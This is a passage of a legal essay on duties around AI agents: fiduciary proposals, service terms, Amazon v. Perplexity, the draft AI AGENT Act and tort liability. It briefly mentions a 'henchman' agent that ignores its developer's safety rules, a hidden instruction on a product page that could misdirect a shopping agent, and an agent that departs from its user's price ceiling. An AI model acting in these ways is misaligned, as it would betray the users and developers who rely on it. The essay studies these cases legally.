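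The word "agent" may make users less watchful. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that people may assume an AI agent is legally theirs, that it is more loyal than a human because it has no self-interest, that agency law would make it loyal, or that it owes them a human agent's duties. Someone who believes this has little reason to check whether another shop sells the phonograph for $300.

Desai and Riedl would use fiduciary duties as goals for engineers. Developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl would add loyalty to the user and disclosure that an AI agent is acting. In another version of their example, the agent picks the more expensive shop because the shop's commitment to ending animal cruelty matches values from the model's training. Nobody takes a commission, but the user pays $50 more than necessary without having agreed to it.

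An advantage of this approach is that engineers can test an agent for conflicts of interest before releasing it. They could offer it identical products at different prices and check whether a commission changes its choice. But a design goal does not give the user a claim. If a developer trained its model to be loyal and later stopped, users would be worse off but could not sue over the change unless the developer also owed them a duty.

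### Making both companies fiduciaries

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to create that duty for developers and deployers alike. Disclosure is not enough for them, because a user who reads about a conflict still cannot see which options the agent rejected. Their proposal has at least four parts:

- Companies must disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
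- They must not let the agent steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
- They must get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The duty would apply only to an agent under the company's control, and only within the task the user delegated. This limit is modeled on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes someone a fiduciary only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with healthcare and finance, where companies already owe fiduciary duties to patients and clients alongside their duties to shareholders. The AI AGENT Act, a draft Senate bill, would also address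 conflicts between users and agent providers. Because users rarely notice disloyalty and usually lose little, the brief adds measures beyond private lawsuits, such as reports to the Federal Trade Commission when agents cause financial damage or seriously depart from instructions.

In the hotel example, the proposal would help the user if the deployer had told the agent to prefer partner hotels, but it might not help if the model had lost track of the $300 ceiling, because an honest mistake is not disloyal. An approval step would have caught that mistake, but an ordinary hotel booking may not be high-stakes enough to require one. The user would still need a contractual promise or a duty of care to recover the $720.

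### Loyalty to millions of users

A duty of loyalty seems hard to apply to developers. If one user sells a phonograph to another and both use agents built on the same model, the developer cannot get the best price for both. A legal agent may serve principals with conflicting interests only if all of them give informed consent, and a developer with millions of users usually doesn't know whose interests conflict. Cheong and colleagues note that fiduciary law fits digital platforms poorly for a similar reason. They add that undivided loyalty could be dangerous because it could produce an AI henchman, an agent that ignores its developer's safety rules for a user's sake.

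The absence of a contract is a smaller problem, because a statute can create duties between parties who have never dealt with each other. The conflict between users is also less serious if the duty consists mainly of prohibitions. A developer can refrain from taking secret commissions on a million purchases at once, because refraining on one user's purchase never requires it to take a commission on another's. In Hohfeld's scheme, each user has a separate claim against the developer. In the phonograph sale, the developer could owe each user a duty not to reveal that user's price limit to the other and not to accept money to favour either side. It would not have to promise either user the best price.

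Investment advisory firms owe fiduciary duties under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 even though they may have thousands of clients, some of whom want the same shares. Cheong and colleagues suggest this law as a model because it coordinates responsibilities among advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets. The henchman problem also has an answer in agency law, since a legal agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions. A developer can therefore block a fraudulent purchase without being disloyal to the user, though it may be disloyal if it blocks a purchase from a cheaper competitor.

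This reply supports a narrower duty than the one in the Stanford brief, which would require companies to act in users' best interests. The brief's own limit also makes it unclear when that duty would cover developers, since a developer that only sells access to a model may not control the finished agent. It seems more workable for the deployer to owe users full loyalty within the task, and for the developer to owe them compliance with a few prohibitions covering the preferences it trains into the model and the data it receives.

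### What the developer and deployer owe each other

Developers and deployers usually have a contract, so their duties to each other are easier to find. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a company use Anthropic's models in products for its own users. The deployer and its users may use the service only as Anthropic's usage policy allows. The deployer must also judge whether the model's outputs suit its product and when a person should review them. It must warn users to check factual statements in the outputs before relying on them. In return, Anthropic may not train its models on content from the deployer's service.

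A user who contracts only with the deployer is not a party to these terms, so the usage policy mainly creates Duty(deployer, developer, users comply with the policy). The deployer can pass the rules on by including them in its contract with users.

The deployer likewise owes Anthropic a duty to warn users, so a user who never received the warning normally has no claim under this contract. The user could have one if a court found that the two companies intended the clause to benefit users. The ban on training resembles the data rule in the Stanford brief, but the deployer holds the claim, not the user whose bookings appear in the data.

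As between the two companies, the clause on human review makes the deployer responsible for adding a price check. The clause cannot settle whether the developer owes the user anything, because the user never agreed to it.

### Who can change or withdraw the service?

These are the main powers under Anthropic's commercial terms:

| Power | Who holds it, and when | What protects the other company |
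|---|---|---|
| Change the terms | Anthropic, 30 days after posting the change or giving notice; immediately if the law has changed | Changes are not retroactive. |
| Raise prices | Anthropic, on the same 30-day basis | The deployer can leave before the new prices apply. |
| End the contract without a reason | Either company | Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. The deployer can leave as soon as it gives notice. |
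| End the contract for a serious breach | Either company | The other has 30 days to put things right. |
| Suspend access | Anthropic, for example if it reasonably believes that the deployer or any user is violating the usage policy | Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give notice, and to restore access once the problem is fixed. |

Some of these protections are immunities. Because changes are not retroactive, Anthropic cannot use new terms to cancel a claim the deployer already has. The deployer also has 30 days in which Anthropic cannot end the contract merely because it wants to. Anthropic may still suspend access during that time if, for example, there is an attack on the service or the law would make it materially more expensive to provide. Under a separate clause, Anthropic does not have to pay for losses from a suspension. A deployer that objects must try to settle the dispute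 informally for 45 days before it can go to arbitration, and it cannot join a class action.

Suspending a deployer's access can harm users who did nothing wrong. Suppose one customer of a travel deployer uses its agent for fraud, and Anthropic suspends the deployer while another customer's agent is halfway through booking a trip. Anthropic's terms give the second customer no claim to continued access. Depending on the deployer's own terms, that customer can ask the deployer for the service they paid for or for a refund. The deployer may be unable to recover its loss from Anthropic, so it has a good reason to keep a second developer's model available.

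When a user subscribes directly to a developer's product, the developer is also the deployer. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, form a contract between the user and the company. According to the *Claude.ai Terms of Service* page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic may suspend or terminate access without notice if it believes the user has broken the terms, or if the law requires it. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, violating the policy can also lead to slower access, and Anthropic may block or modify the model's outputs. For comparison, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Terms* include OpenAI's suspension clause, under which OpenAI may also suspend access when it decides, in its sole discretion, that this is necessary to prevent harm. OpenAI promises to try to give advance notice.

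Because Anthropic can suspend a user it "believes" has broken the terms, an innocent user may have to show that the company did not really hold that belief or acted in bad faith. That is much harder to prove than innocence. If the power covered only actual breaches, the user could argue that Anthropic had no power to suspend them. Even if the user wins months later, that won't complete a booking the suspension interrupted.

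A duty of loyalty could cover unfinished tasks without removing the power to suspend. American lawyers who stop acting for a client must take reasonable steps to protect the client's interests, such as giving notice and handing over papers. A similar rule for AI agents could require the deployer to tell the user at once which bookings the agent has made, the deadline for cancelling each one, and which bookings it has not made.

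## May an agent use another company's platform on the user's say-so?

An agent that buys a phonograph or books a room usually does so on another company's website, and it may have to sign in to the user's account there. The user has agreed to this, but the company that runs the site may not want the agent to use it.

The shop's terms of service normally allow the customer to use an account, which gives Privilege(user, shop, use the account). That does not settle whether the deployer may use the account too. The law could give any of three answers:

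- The user has a power to let the deployer in, and using it ends the shop's claim that the deployer stay out. Tenants are usually in this position, since they can invite a friend home without asking the landlord.
- The user has no such power, so the shop has an immunity and keeps its claim. A dinner guest cannot invite a friend to the host's house.
- Only the user enters, and the software is something the user brings along, like a dinner guest's walking stick. The deployer then needs no permission, but the shop may still object to the stick.

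An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), points to the second answer. Users had voluntarily shared their Facebook login details with a company so that it could access their accounts. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access. The company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute, by carrying on after a cease-and-desist letter. The court compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun, where the bank can ban him despite the friend's permission.

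### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Rijo (2026) describes how the browser and agent work in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the user's computer, where it requests and displays Amazon's pages. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

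According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later under the CFAA and a similar California statute. It alleged that Perplexity had deliberately set up Comet not to identify itself, and called this a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

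Perplexity publicly replied that Amazon did not believe in people's "right to hire labor" or to have an assistant act for them. MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* reports that the company made two narrower arguments in court. Its main argument was that customers use Comet to reach Amazon, so Perplexity no more accesses Amazon than Apple does when somebody shops there with Safari. Its fallback was that account holders had authorised any access Perplexity did have.

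Amazon replied that an agent does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity had said the Assistant behaved like an efficient human shopper. Amazon also called users intermediaries between Perplexity and Amazon's site, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation (The Fashion Law, *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*). The order never took effect because the courts put it on hold during the appeal.

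On 4 August three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person, including a company. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their conclusion that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They held that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, and that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. The California statute is broader, but it also applies only to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access, so that claim failed too.

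The judges added that courts should read unclear criminal statutes narrowly. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent.

The phrase about a tool, which has attracted most of the attention, cannot decide the case alone. Perplexity is a company, so it is a person under the statute, and a person can break into a computer with a tool. The result depended on where the software ran and which machine contacted Amazon. The judges took these facts largely from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which a digital rights group and four other organisations filed in support of Perplexity. According to that brief, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. A deployer that runs its agent on its own servers and requests pages from there might well lose on the same reasoning.

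The judges also left *Power Ventures* in place and limited their holding to "access" under the hacking statutes on the record before them. Because they decided that only the user accesses the platform, they did not need to decide whether a user has the power to authorize a deployer to access it.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case went back to the district court.

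### What Amazon can still do

Perplexity won at most a privilege to use Amazon's platform, not a claim to be let in. Amazon may still try to block agents by technical means, and the judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

That footnote is less favourable to customers. If the user is the one who enters, the user also breaks the shop's rules, which could mean Duty(user, Amazon, use no unauthorised agent). The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He thinks that if courts enforce every such term, people risk liability whenever they visit a site without studying its rules, but if courts don't, a company's clear refusal has no legal support.

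Amazon has since used both technical blocking and its contract terms against AI agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity.

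The new complaint also relies more on contract than on hacking law. A contract claim would normally require Perplexity itself to have agreed to Amazon's conditions. Otherwise Amazon would need a tort claim, such as one for inducing customers to break their contracts, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left tort claims open. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly. If evidence showed that they do, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

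Amazon's stronger objections to Muse are about security. It says the agent does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. A shop that cannot recognise an agent has trouble telling it from a thief with a stolen password. On the login details, Meta says that Muse uses what people enter without being able to see their passwords or payment details. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, but this seems mostly a commercial worry, and many customers would regard skipping those pages as a benefit.

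An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying those apps should work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for small businesses but less convincing for a company that so many people depend on. The same principle would apply to Amazon's own "Buy for Me" agent, which shops on other companies' websites.

### Positions under the AI AGENT Act

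Congress could settle the question in the user's favour. Senator Mark Warner's office released the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June 2026, and Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. In the draft, a "custodial user agent" is software that has a user's express authorisation, limited in scope and revocable, to deal with a large platform. Its "provider" is the company that operates or offers it, usually the deployer. Users who run their own agents also count as providers.

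The draft covers only platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in some month of the past year. This would very probably include Amazon, but not a single hotel's website. These are the main positions in the June draft:

| Clause | Position | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Power to designate an agent from a registered provider as "authorized representative" | User |
| 3(b), 3(h) | Duty to keep an interface open to agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms | Platform |
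| 3(c) | Power to revoke the designation | User |
| 3(d), 3(e) | Powers to evaluate registrations and to deregister providers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| 3(f), 3(h) | Powers to refuse some agents, limit traffic, charge fees and set security standards | Platform |
| 3(g) | Duties of loyalty, care, privacy, record-keeping and non-delegation | "A custodial user agent" |

The user's position under clause 3(a) is mainly a power, though the clause calls it a "right". By designating an agent, the user puts the platform under a duty to deal with the agent "on the same terms as a user". This is the tenant's answer, except that clause 3(j) gives an agent no greater access than its user has. A customer whom Amazon has banned could not get back in by sending an agent.

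A platform could not easily take this power away by contract. It would violate the Act by changing its terms of use in order to deny access unreasonably, or in a way that substantially had that effect. An existing ban on agents seems to conflict with the general duty to offer fair terms, even though it is not a change.

The draft is less clear about hacking law. It leaves intact any "privacy or security provision of Federal law", and a platform might argue that this includes the CFAA. The better reading is that access cannot be unauthorised if a federal statute requires the platform to allow it, but adding a sentence to say this would avoid the dispute. Other proposals would amend the CFAA itself.

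### Duties on the software

Most of the duties in clause 3(g) resemble those of a human fiduciary, and Warner's office calls them "fiduciary-like" in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*. The agent must protect the user's data and may not sell it or use it for advertising. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and may not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must also keep real-time records and give them to the user on request. This last duty gives the user a power as well as a claim, because the request creates the duty to hand over the records, much as a Hungarian citizen's inquiry obliges a local representative to declare their assets.

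Oddly, the draft provides that a custodial user agent "shall" do these things, though it defines that agent as software. One could read this literally, as the kind of duty *Law-Following AI* proposes for an entity that has no rights. No principle of drafting prevents Congress from imposing such a duty. But the draft gives the software no assets and provides no way to bring it before a court.

The drafters seem to have used "agent" as shorthand for the company. They let a custodial user agent file complaints with the FTC, which a company would do in practice, and the section-by-section summary refers to providers filing them. The summary also describes the duties at one point as a provider's.

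The shorthand could matter to the user who paid $350 for a phonograph that another shop sold for $300. The loyalty clause forbids actions that "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". The $70 commission goes to the company rather than the software, so the clause, read literally, might not apply. A court would probably read it broadly enough to cover the company, or rely on the neighbouring ban on foreseeable harm to the user. Replacing "agent" with "agent or its provider" would make clear that the clause covers the company.

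Under the draft's non-delegation rule, an agent may not transfer the user's authority to an AI system that another entity operates unless the user has given express, specific and revocable authorisation. Many deployers send every step of a task to a model on a developer's servers. The draft leaves open whether this counts as a transfer, which affects nearly every agent that a deployer builds on another company's model. If it does count, these deployers need the user's authorisation before they can do anything, and the developer's model takes on the same duties as the agent. If it doesn't, a deployer might pass most of the decisions to another company without telling the user.

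### One violation or a pattern of them

Suppose the hotel agent makes its $540 booking through a travel platform large enough for the Act to cover. Even if the agent was carefully designed, that single booking violates clause 3(g) because it goes against the user's directions.

The deployer's responsibility for a violation is much less clear. Clause 3(g)(2) attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider for deregistration and enforcement, which seems to imply that a single violation is attributed only to the software. Yet clause 3(e) requires the FTC to make rules for deregistering any provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, without mentioning a pattern. The section-by-section summary refers to "repeat violations", which supports the narrower reading that the provider is responsible only for a pattern, but the summary does not bind a court.

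The penalty clause applies to "any person who violates section 3", and software is not a person. There may be nobody to fine if courts do not attribute the booking to the deployer.

The deployer has its own duty to maintain "reasonable measures" that keep its agents in compliance. The missing $900 price check could breach that duty even if only one booking went wrong. The gap therefore covers only isolated errors by agents whose providers took reasonable precautions.

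There is a case for leaving that gap, because any agent that handles enough tasks will sometimes fail, and deregistering providers after one mistake would soon empty the register. But the draft sets no threshold for what counts as a pattern. An agent that ignores a price ceiling in one booking out of a thousand will do it a thousand times in a million bookings. A regulator could call that a pattern, and the provider could object that the error rate is only 0.1 percent. Separate rules for compensation and deregistration would work better. Every violation would be attributed to the provider when users seek compensation, but only a pattern would justify deregistration.

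### Duties the user cannot waive

Under clause 3(g)(3), nobody can waive, limit or modify these duties "by contract, by terms of service, or by any form of user consent". The provider therefore has a disability (it cannot reduce its duties by rewriting its terms), and the user has the matching immunity. This protection is stronger than that of the common law of agency, where the terms can reduce what a fiduciary owes.

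The user also has a disability, because the user cannot release the provider from its duty. In Hohfeld's scheme, the provider therefore has a correlative immunity against being released, even though it would rather not have one.

The user still controls part of what the duties require. A user can raise the ceiling to $540 before the agent books, and the booking then follows the new instruction without the user waiving anything. Approving the booking afterwards is harder to classify, since the agent had already violated the old instruction. Ratifying the contract might bind the user to the hotel, but the FTC could still treat the booking as a violation.

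Under the draft, however, a user cannot consent to disloyalty. Suppose an agent is free because its provider earns commissions, and a user who knows about the $300 phonograph is happy to pay $350 to support the service. Under agency law, the user's informed consent to that type of transaction would make the commission lawful. The draft might still prohibit it, because the purchase benefits the provider at the user's expense. The summary would allow affiliate links only if the agent has not put its own interests above the consumer's.

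The drafters have good reason to distrust consent, which on most websites means a click on terms that hardly anyone reads. But that is a better reason to ban waivers in terms of service than to ban all waivers. Adopting the Restatement's test for informed consent would protect most users and still let the few who understand the bargain accept it.

### When a platform may refuse

Under the draft, a platform may refuse an agent whose provider has not registered, one that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", or one whose user has withdrawn consent. It may also limit traffic and charge reasonable fees above a threshold, so long as these are proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. The summary gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour.

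Platforms would probably cite security standards most often when refusing agents. A platform must set these standards where reasonably necessary to address a threat, and file them publicly with the FTC. If it refuses an agent under them, it must explain why to the agent's provider and the FTC. The provider then has 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft brackets that figure as provisional. The platform may keep the agent out until the provider shows compliance. The provider can appeal, and the FTC may grant access if the refusal was arbitrary or lacked support.

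Under these rules, Amazon could insist that Muse identify itself and handle passwords safely. Amazon's complaint about personalisation would not fit any of the listed grounds. Still, Amazon could make its decision before any dispute was heard, and a small provider may not survive a long appeal.

Platforms have reason to want that advantage. A signed-in agent may be able to see a customer's address and order history and spend money, and a hidden instruction on a product page could misdirect it. Registration offers limited protection at first, because the FTC may let providers register by attesting to their own compliance and then has 180 days to evaluate them. During that time, a dishonest provider could do a lot of damage if the platform's own standards did not catch it.

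The timetable also looks ambitious. Within 180 days of enactment, the FTC would have to write rules for verifying users' requests, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to identify or develop the technical standards. The FTC would have a year to finish the main regulations with three financial regulators, but the Act would take effect after a year even if the regulations were late. The user's power covers only agents from registered providers, so users could not exercise that power while the register was delayed.

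### Who can enforce it, and what it omits

The FTC would enforce the Act, treating a violation like a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. It would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. That could deter a company from taking secret commissions on 10,000 phonographs, because the fine would not depend on how many buyers noticed.

Users can complain to the FTC, but the draft has no clause letting them or state attorneys general sue. Courts have long refused to let private parties sue under the FTC Act. So the user who wants $720 back would have to rely on contract or negligence law, which the draft leaves in place because it displaces only inconsistent state law. The new duties might help by showing a court what a careful provider does.

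The draft also has no rule on when an agent binds its user or who bears the loss from an error. It would require the FTC to set up a working group with eight other federal officials and agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group's task covers harm to businesses and the government but not to users, and it doesn't include deciding who pays for mistakes.

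The technical standards may affect that decision anyway. They are to include credentials that show what a user has delegated and within what limits. If a credential showed the travel platform that the agent could spend at most $300 a night, the platform could hardly claim it reasonably believed the user had authorised $540. If the credential showed only that the user had designated an agent to book travel, the words "authorized representative" would strengthen the case for holding the user to the whole $1,620.

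## Who owes a duty to a stranger whom an AI agent harms?

A hotel that took a $540 booking can argue about a contract, but somebody who never dealt with the agent has to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract. Suppose a user leaving home for a week in January tells a home-management agent to keep the heating bill as low as possible. The agent turns the heating off, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does $8,000 of damage to the flat below. The downstairs neighbour has no contract with the user, the deployer that sells the agent, or the developer of its model.

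The neighbour could argue that one of them was careless, that one of them is liable for the agent's actions as an employer is for an employee's, or that the agent was a defective product.

### Carelessness

To win a negligence claim, a stranger harmed by an AI agent must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The user would have to take care in choosing and instructing the agent, the deployer in building it, and the developer in training and testing the model.

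American courts sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Suppose the deployer has 100,000 customers and could spend $20,000 on a rule that keeps every home above 10°C. Without the rule, one home in 10,000 floods a neighbour each winter, causing $8,000 in damage. Those ten floods would cost $80,000 a winter, more than the rule, so a careful deployer would have added it.

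The case against the user is weaker. Most people know that pipes freeze, but a user may reasonably assume that a product that manages heating takes this into account. The case would be stronger if the user had noticed the agent do the same thing the week before.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, doubt that negligence law can deal adequately with autonomous systems. The user can say they gave a lawful, general instruction, the developer can say it built a general-purpose tool, and the system's independence makes it hard to tell what either should have foreseen. One of their examples is a driverless Cruise car that dragged a trapped pedestrian after a collision in October 2023. They argue that because there is no driver to blame, a court has to look for fault in the car's design, and that negligence law is poorly suited to this.

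The example seems to count against them. Investigators found that the car's sensors had tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the crash as a side collision and began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over. A court can ask whether a careful company would have tested for that situation. Foreseeability normally concerns the general kind of harm, so the neighbour needn't show that anyone predicted the exact commands the agent sent to the thermostat. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) takes a similar argument by Lior seriously, but replies that it only helps to show that somebody owed a duty. It doesn't divide the fault between the user and the companies.

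Causation can also be hard to prove, because the pipe may have been old and might have burst anyway. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares such problems to medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have saved the patient. Some courts compensate for the lost chance in such cases. If a working temperature rule had only a 40 percent chance of preventing the flood, the neighbour could not prove that its absence probably caused the damage. A court that applied the lost-chance rule could still award 40 percent of $8,000, or $3,200. Courts have mostly limited that rule to medical cases, so the neighbour would be asking the court to extend it.

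The neighbour has one advantage over the hotel, because water damaged the neighbour's property. American courts generally recognise no duty in negligence to protect strangers from purely financial loss. A hotel that turned away other guests because of an unauthorised booking has lost only money, so its negligence claim against the developer is probably weak.

A fault-based rule can also put the blame on whoever was closest to the harm. After a fatal crash involving an Uber test vehicle in 2018, a prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In a civil case, a claimant who cannot see a company's records likewise has a reason to sue the user instead.

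### Answering for someone else's wrong

Under *respondeat superior*, a form of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's tort even if the employer took every possible care. If an employed caretaker had turned off the heating, the neighbour would have to prove that the caretaker was an employee, was careless, and was doing the job at the time. The neighbour's first claim is Claim(neighbour, caretaker, take care). The employer owes money because the caretaker breached the corresponding duty.

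As O'Keefe noted, an AI agent without duties cannot commit the tort that this doctrine requires. This differs from a case in which an employee did wrong but cannot be sued. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928), an employee had carelessly injured his wife, who could not sue him because New York did not then allow tort claims between spouses. The company argued that it should escape liability too, but the state's highest court disagreed because the injury was still a wrong. The husband was immune from suit, but he had broken a duty. Software has no duty to break, so the same reasoning does not make the user or the deployer liable.

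A court could still find that the employer itself was careless. The law also holds some owners liable for harm done by things that cannot commit a wrong. Under the usual American rules, the owner of a tiger is liable for injuries it causes, however good the cage, and the owner of a dog is liable in the same way after learning that the dog is unusually dangerous. A court or legislature would have to extend these rules to software, but they show that liability need not depend on a wrong by the agent.

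Vicarious liability also has a limit for independent contractors: a person who hires one, such as a plumber, is normally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. The main test is whether the hirer controls how the work is done or only sets the result. A user who says "keep the bill low" has set only a result, which makes the agent look more like a contractor. The neighbour could sue a human plumber, but when the agent is software, the comparison helps the neighbour only if a company is treated as the contractor.

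### A defective product

A company in the business of selling a product owes a duty to anyone a defect may foreseeably injure, including bystanders. If an item departs from its intended design, the injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. If the design itself is at fault, most American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That question is close to asking whether the deployer should have added the temperature rule. Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective.

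American courts have often refused to call software a product, reasoning that it supplies only information and ideas. This may be changing. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, to proceed in a case about a user's death. The court distinguished the chatbot's design from the content of its messages. Mukherjee and Chang suspect that the decision will be of limited use against purely functional agents, which lack the humanlike features at issue. One could argue the opposite, because an agent that turns off the heating has a direct physical effect, which makes it less like a book than a chatbot is. The European Union has avoided the dispute by counting software as a product in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026.

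The developer has a further defence if it only supplied the model. Under American law, a component seller is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product and the integration made that product defective. A model that suits most tasks may not be defective just because a deployer connected it to a thermostat without limits. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also sees essential gaps in liability, especially for developers.

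Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help the neighbour, who would no longer need to describe a better design for a model that hardly anyone understands. But a manufacturing defect traditionally affects one item in a batch, such as a cracked bottle, while every copy of a model comes from the same data. A claimant would need some independent standard for the data the developer meant to use. Without one, the proposal comes close to making the developer liable for every error.

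Product liability also mainly covers injury and damage to property. It would help the neighbour with the flooded flat, but usually not someone whose reputation or finances the agent has harmed.

### When a court treats the company as the actor

A claimant can avoid some of these problems by showing that a company itself did the harmful thing. *Mobley v. Workday* is the most important American example. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, which sells the software but would not have been his employer, alleging race, age and disability discrimination.

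In 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the case to continue. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found no support for the claim that Workday recruits candidates, so it was not an employment agency. But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She relied heavily on how much the software decided automatically.

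The legal agent in this ruling is Workday, and the software is its tool. Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, so Workday can owe applicants a duty of its own. Vicarious liability would instead make the employer liable for its agent's wrong. Mobley's main age claim also does not depend on anyone's intent, because it alleges *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice falls more heavily on older applicants.

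In 2025 the court provisionally allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Mobley could then notify people in a similar position and invite them to join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Workday argues that the age discrimination statute lets only employees bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading.

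On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' added claims. She held that California's discrimination law can apply because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the law can cover people outside California who apply for jobs outside the state. She also kept a claim that the software rejects applicants based on signs of disability, such as gaps in work history. In July, Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) that Workday had been denied permission to appeal immediately on the age claim. The parties were still exchanging evidence. Nobody has proved that Workday discriminated,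 and the company says that its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

The neighbour with the flooded flat cannot rely directly on this result, because ordinary negligence law has no clause that extends an employer's duties to its agents. But *Mobley* weakens the argument that a vendor only supplies a tool. If a vendor takes over a decision that its customer used to make, a court may treat the decision as the vendor's.

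In 2026, a German court treated the AI summaries in Google's search results as Google's own statements. A search engine in Germany is usually liable for what other people's pages say about someone only after it learns of a clear violation. If a summary is Google's own statement, Google owes a duty to the person it describes even before learning of a violation. The court also does not need to decide whether software can defame anyone.

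### Doing without the agent's intention

Some torts and most serious crimes require intention or knowledge, which an AI agent may not have. Legal scholars have proposed several substitutes for these mental states.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would apply objective standards to AI agents, and through the agents to the people and companies that design, deploy and use them. They note that the law already has two ways to avoid inquiring into actual intent. It can presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, or it can ignore intention and require reasonable care. Without such standards for AI agents, a company could reduce its duties by replacing its employees with software.

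In copyright, for example, they would ask whether an AI company had taken reasonable steps to reduce infringement, instead of examining each output. In defamation, they argue that rules requiring a guilty state of mind exist so that people are not afraid to speak, and that software cannot be afraid. This argument is less convincing when a person uses the software to speak, because a blogger who asks an AI agent to help criticise a senator has as much reason to fear a lawsuit as one who types every word.

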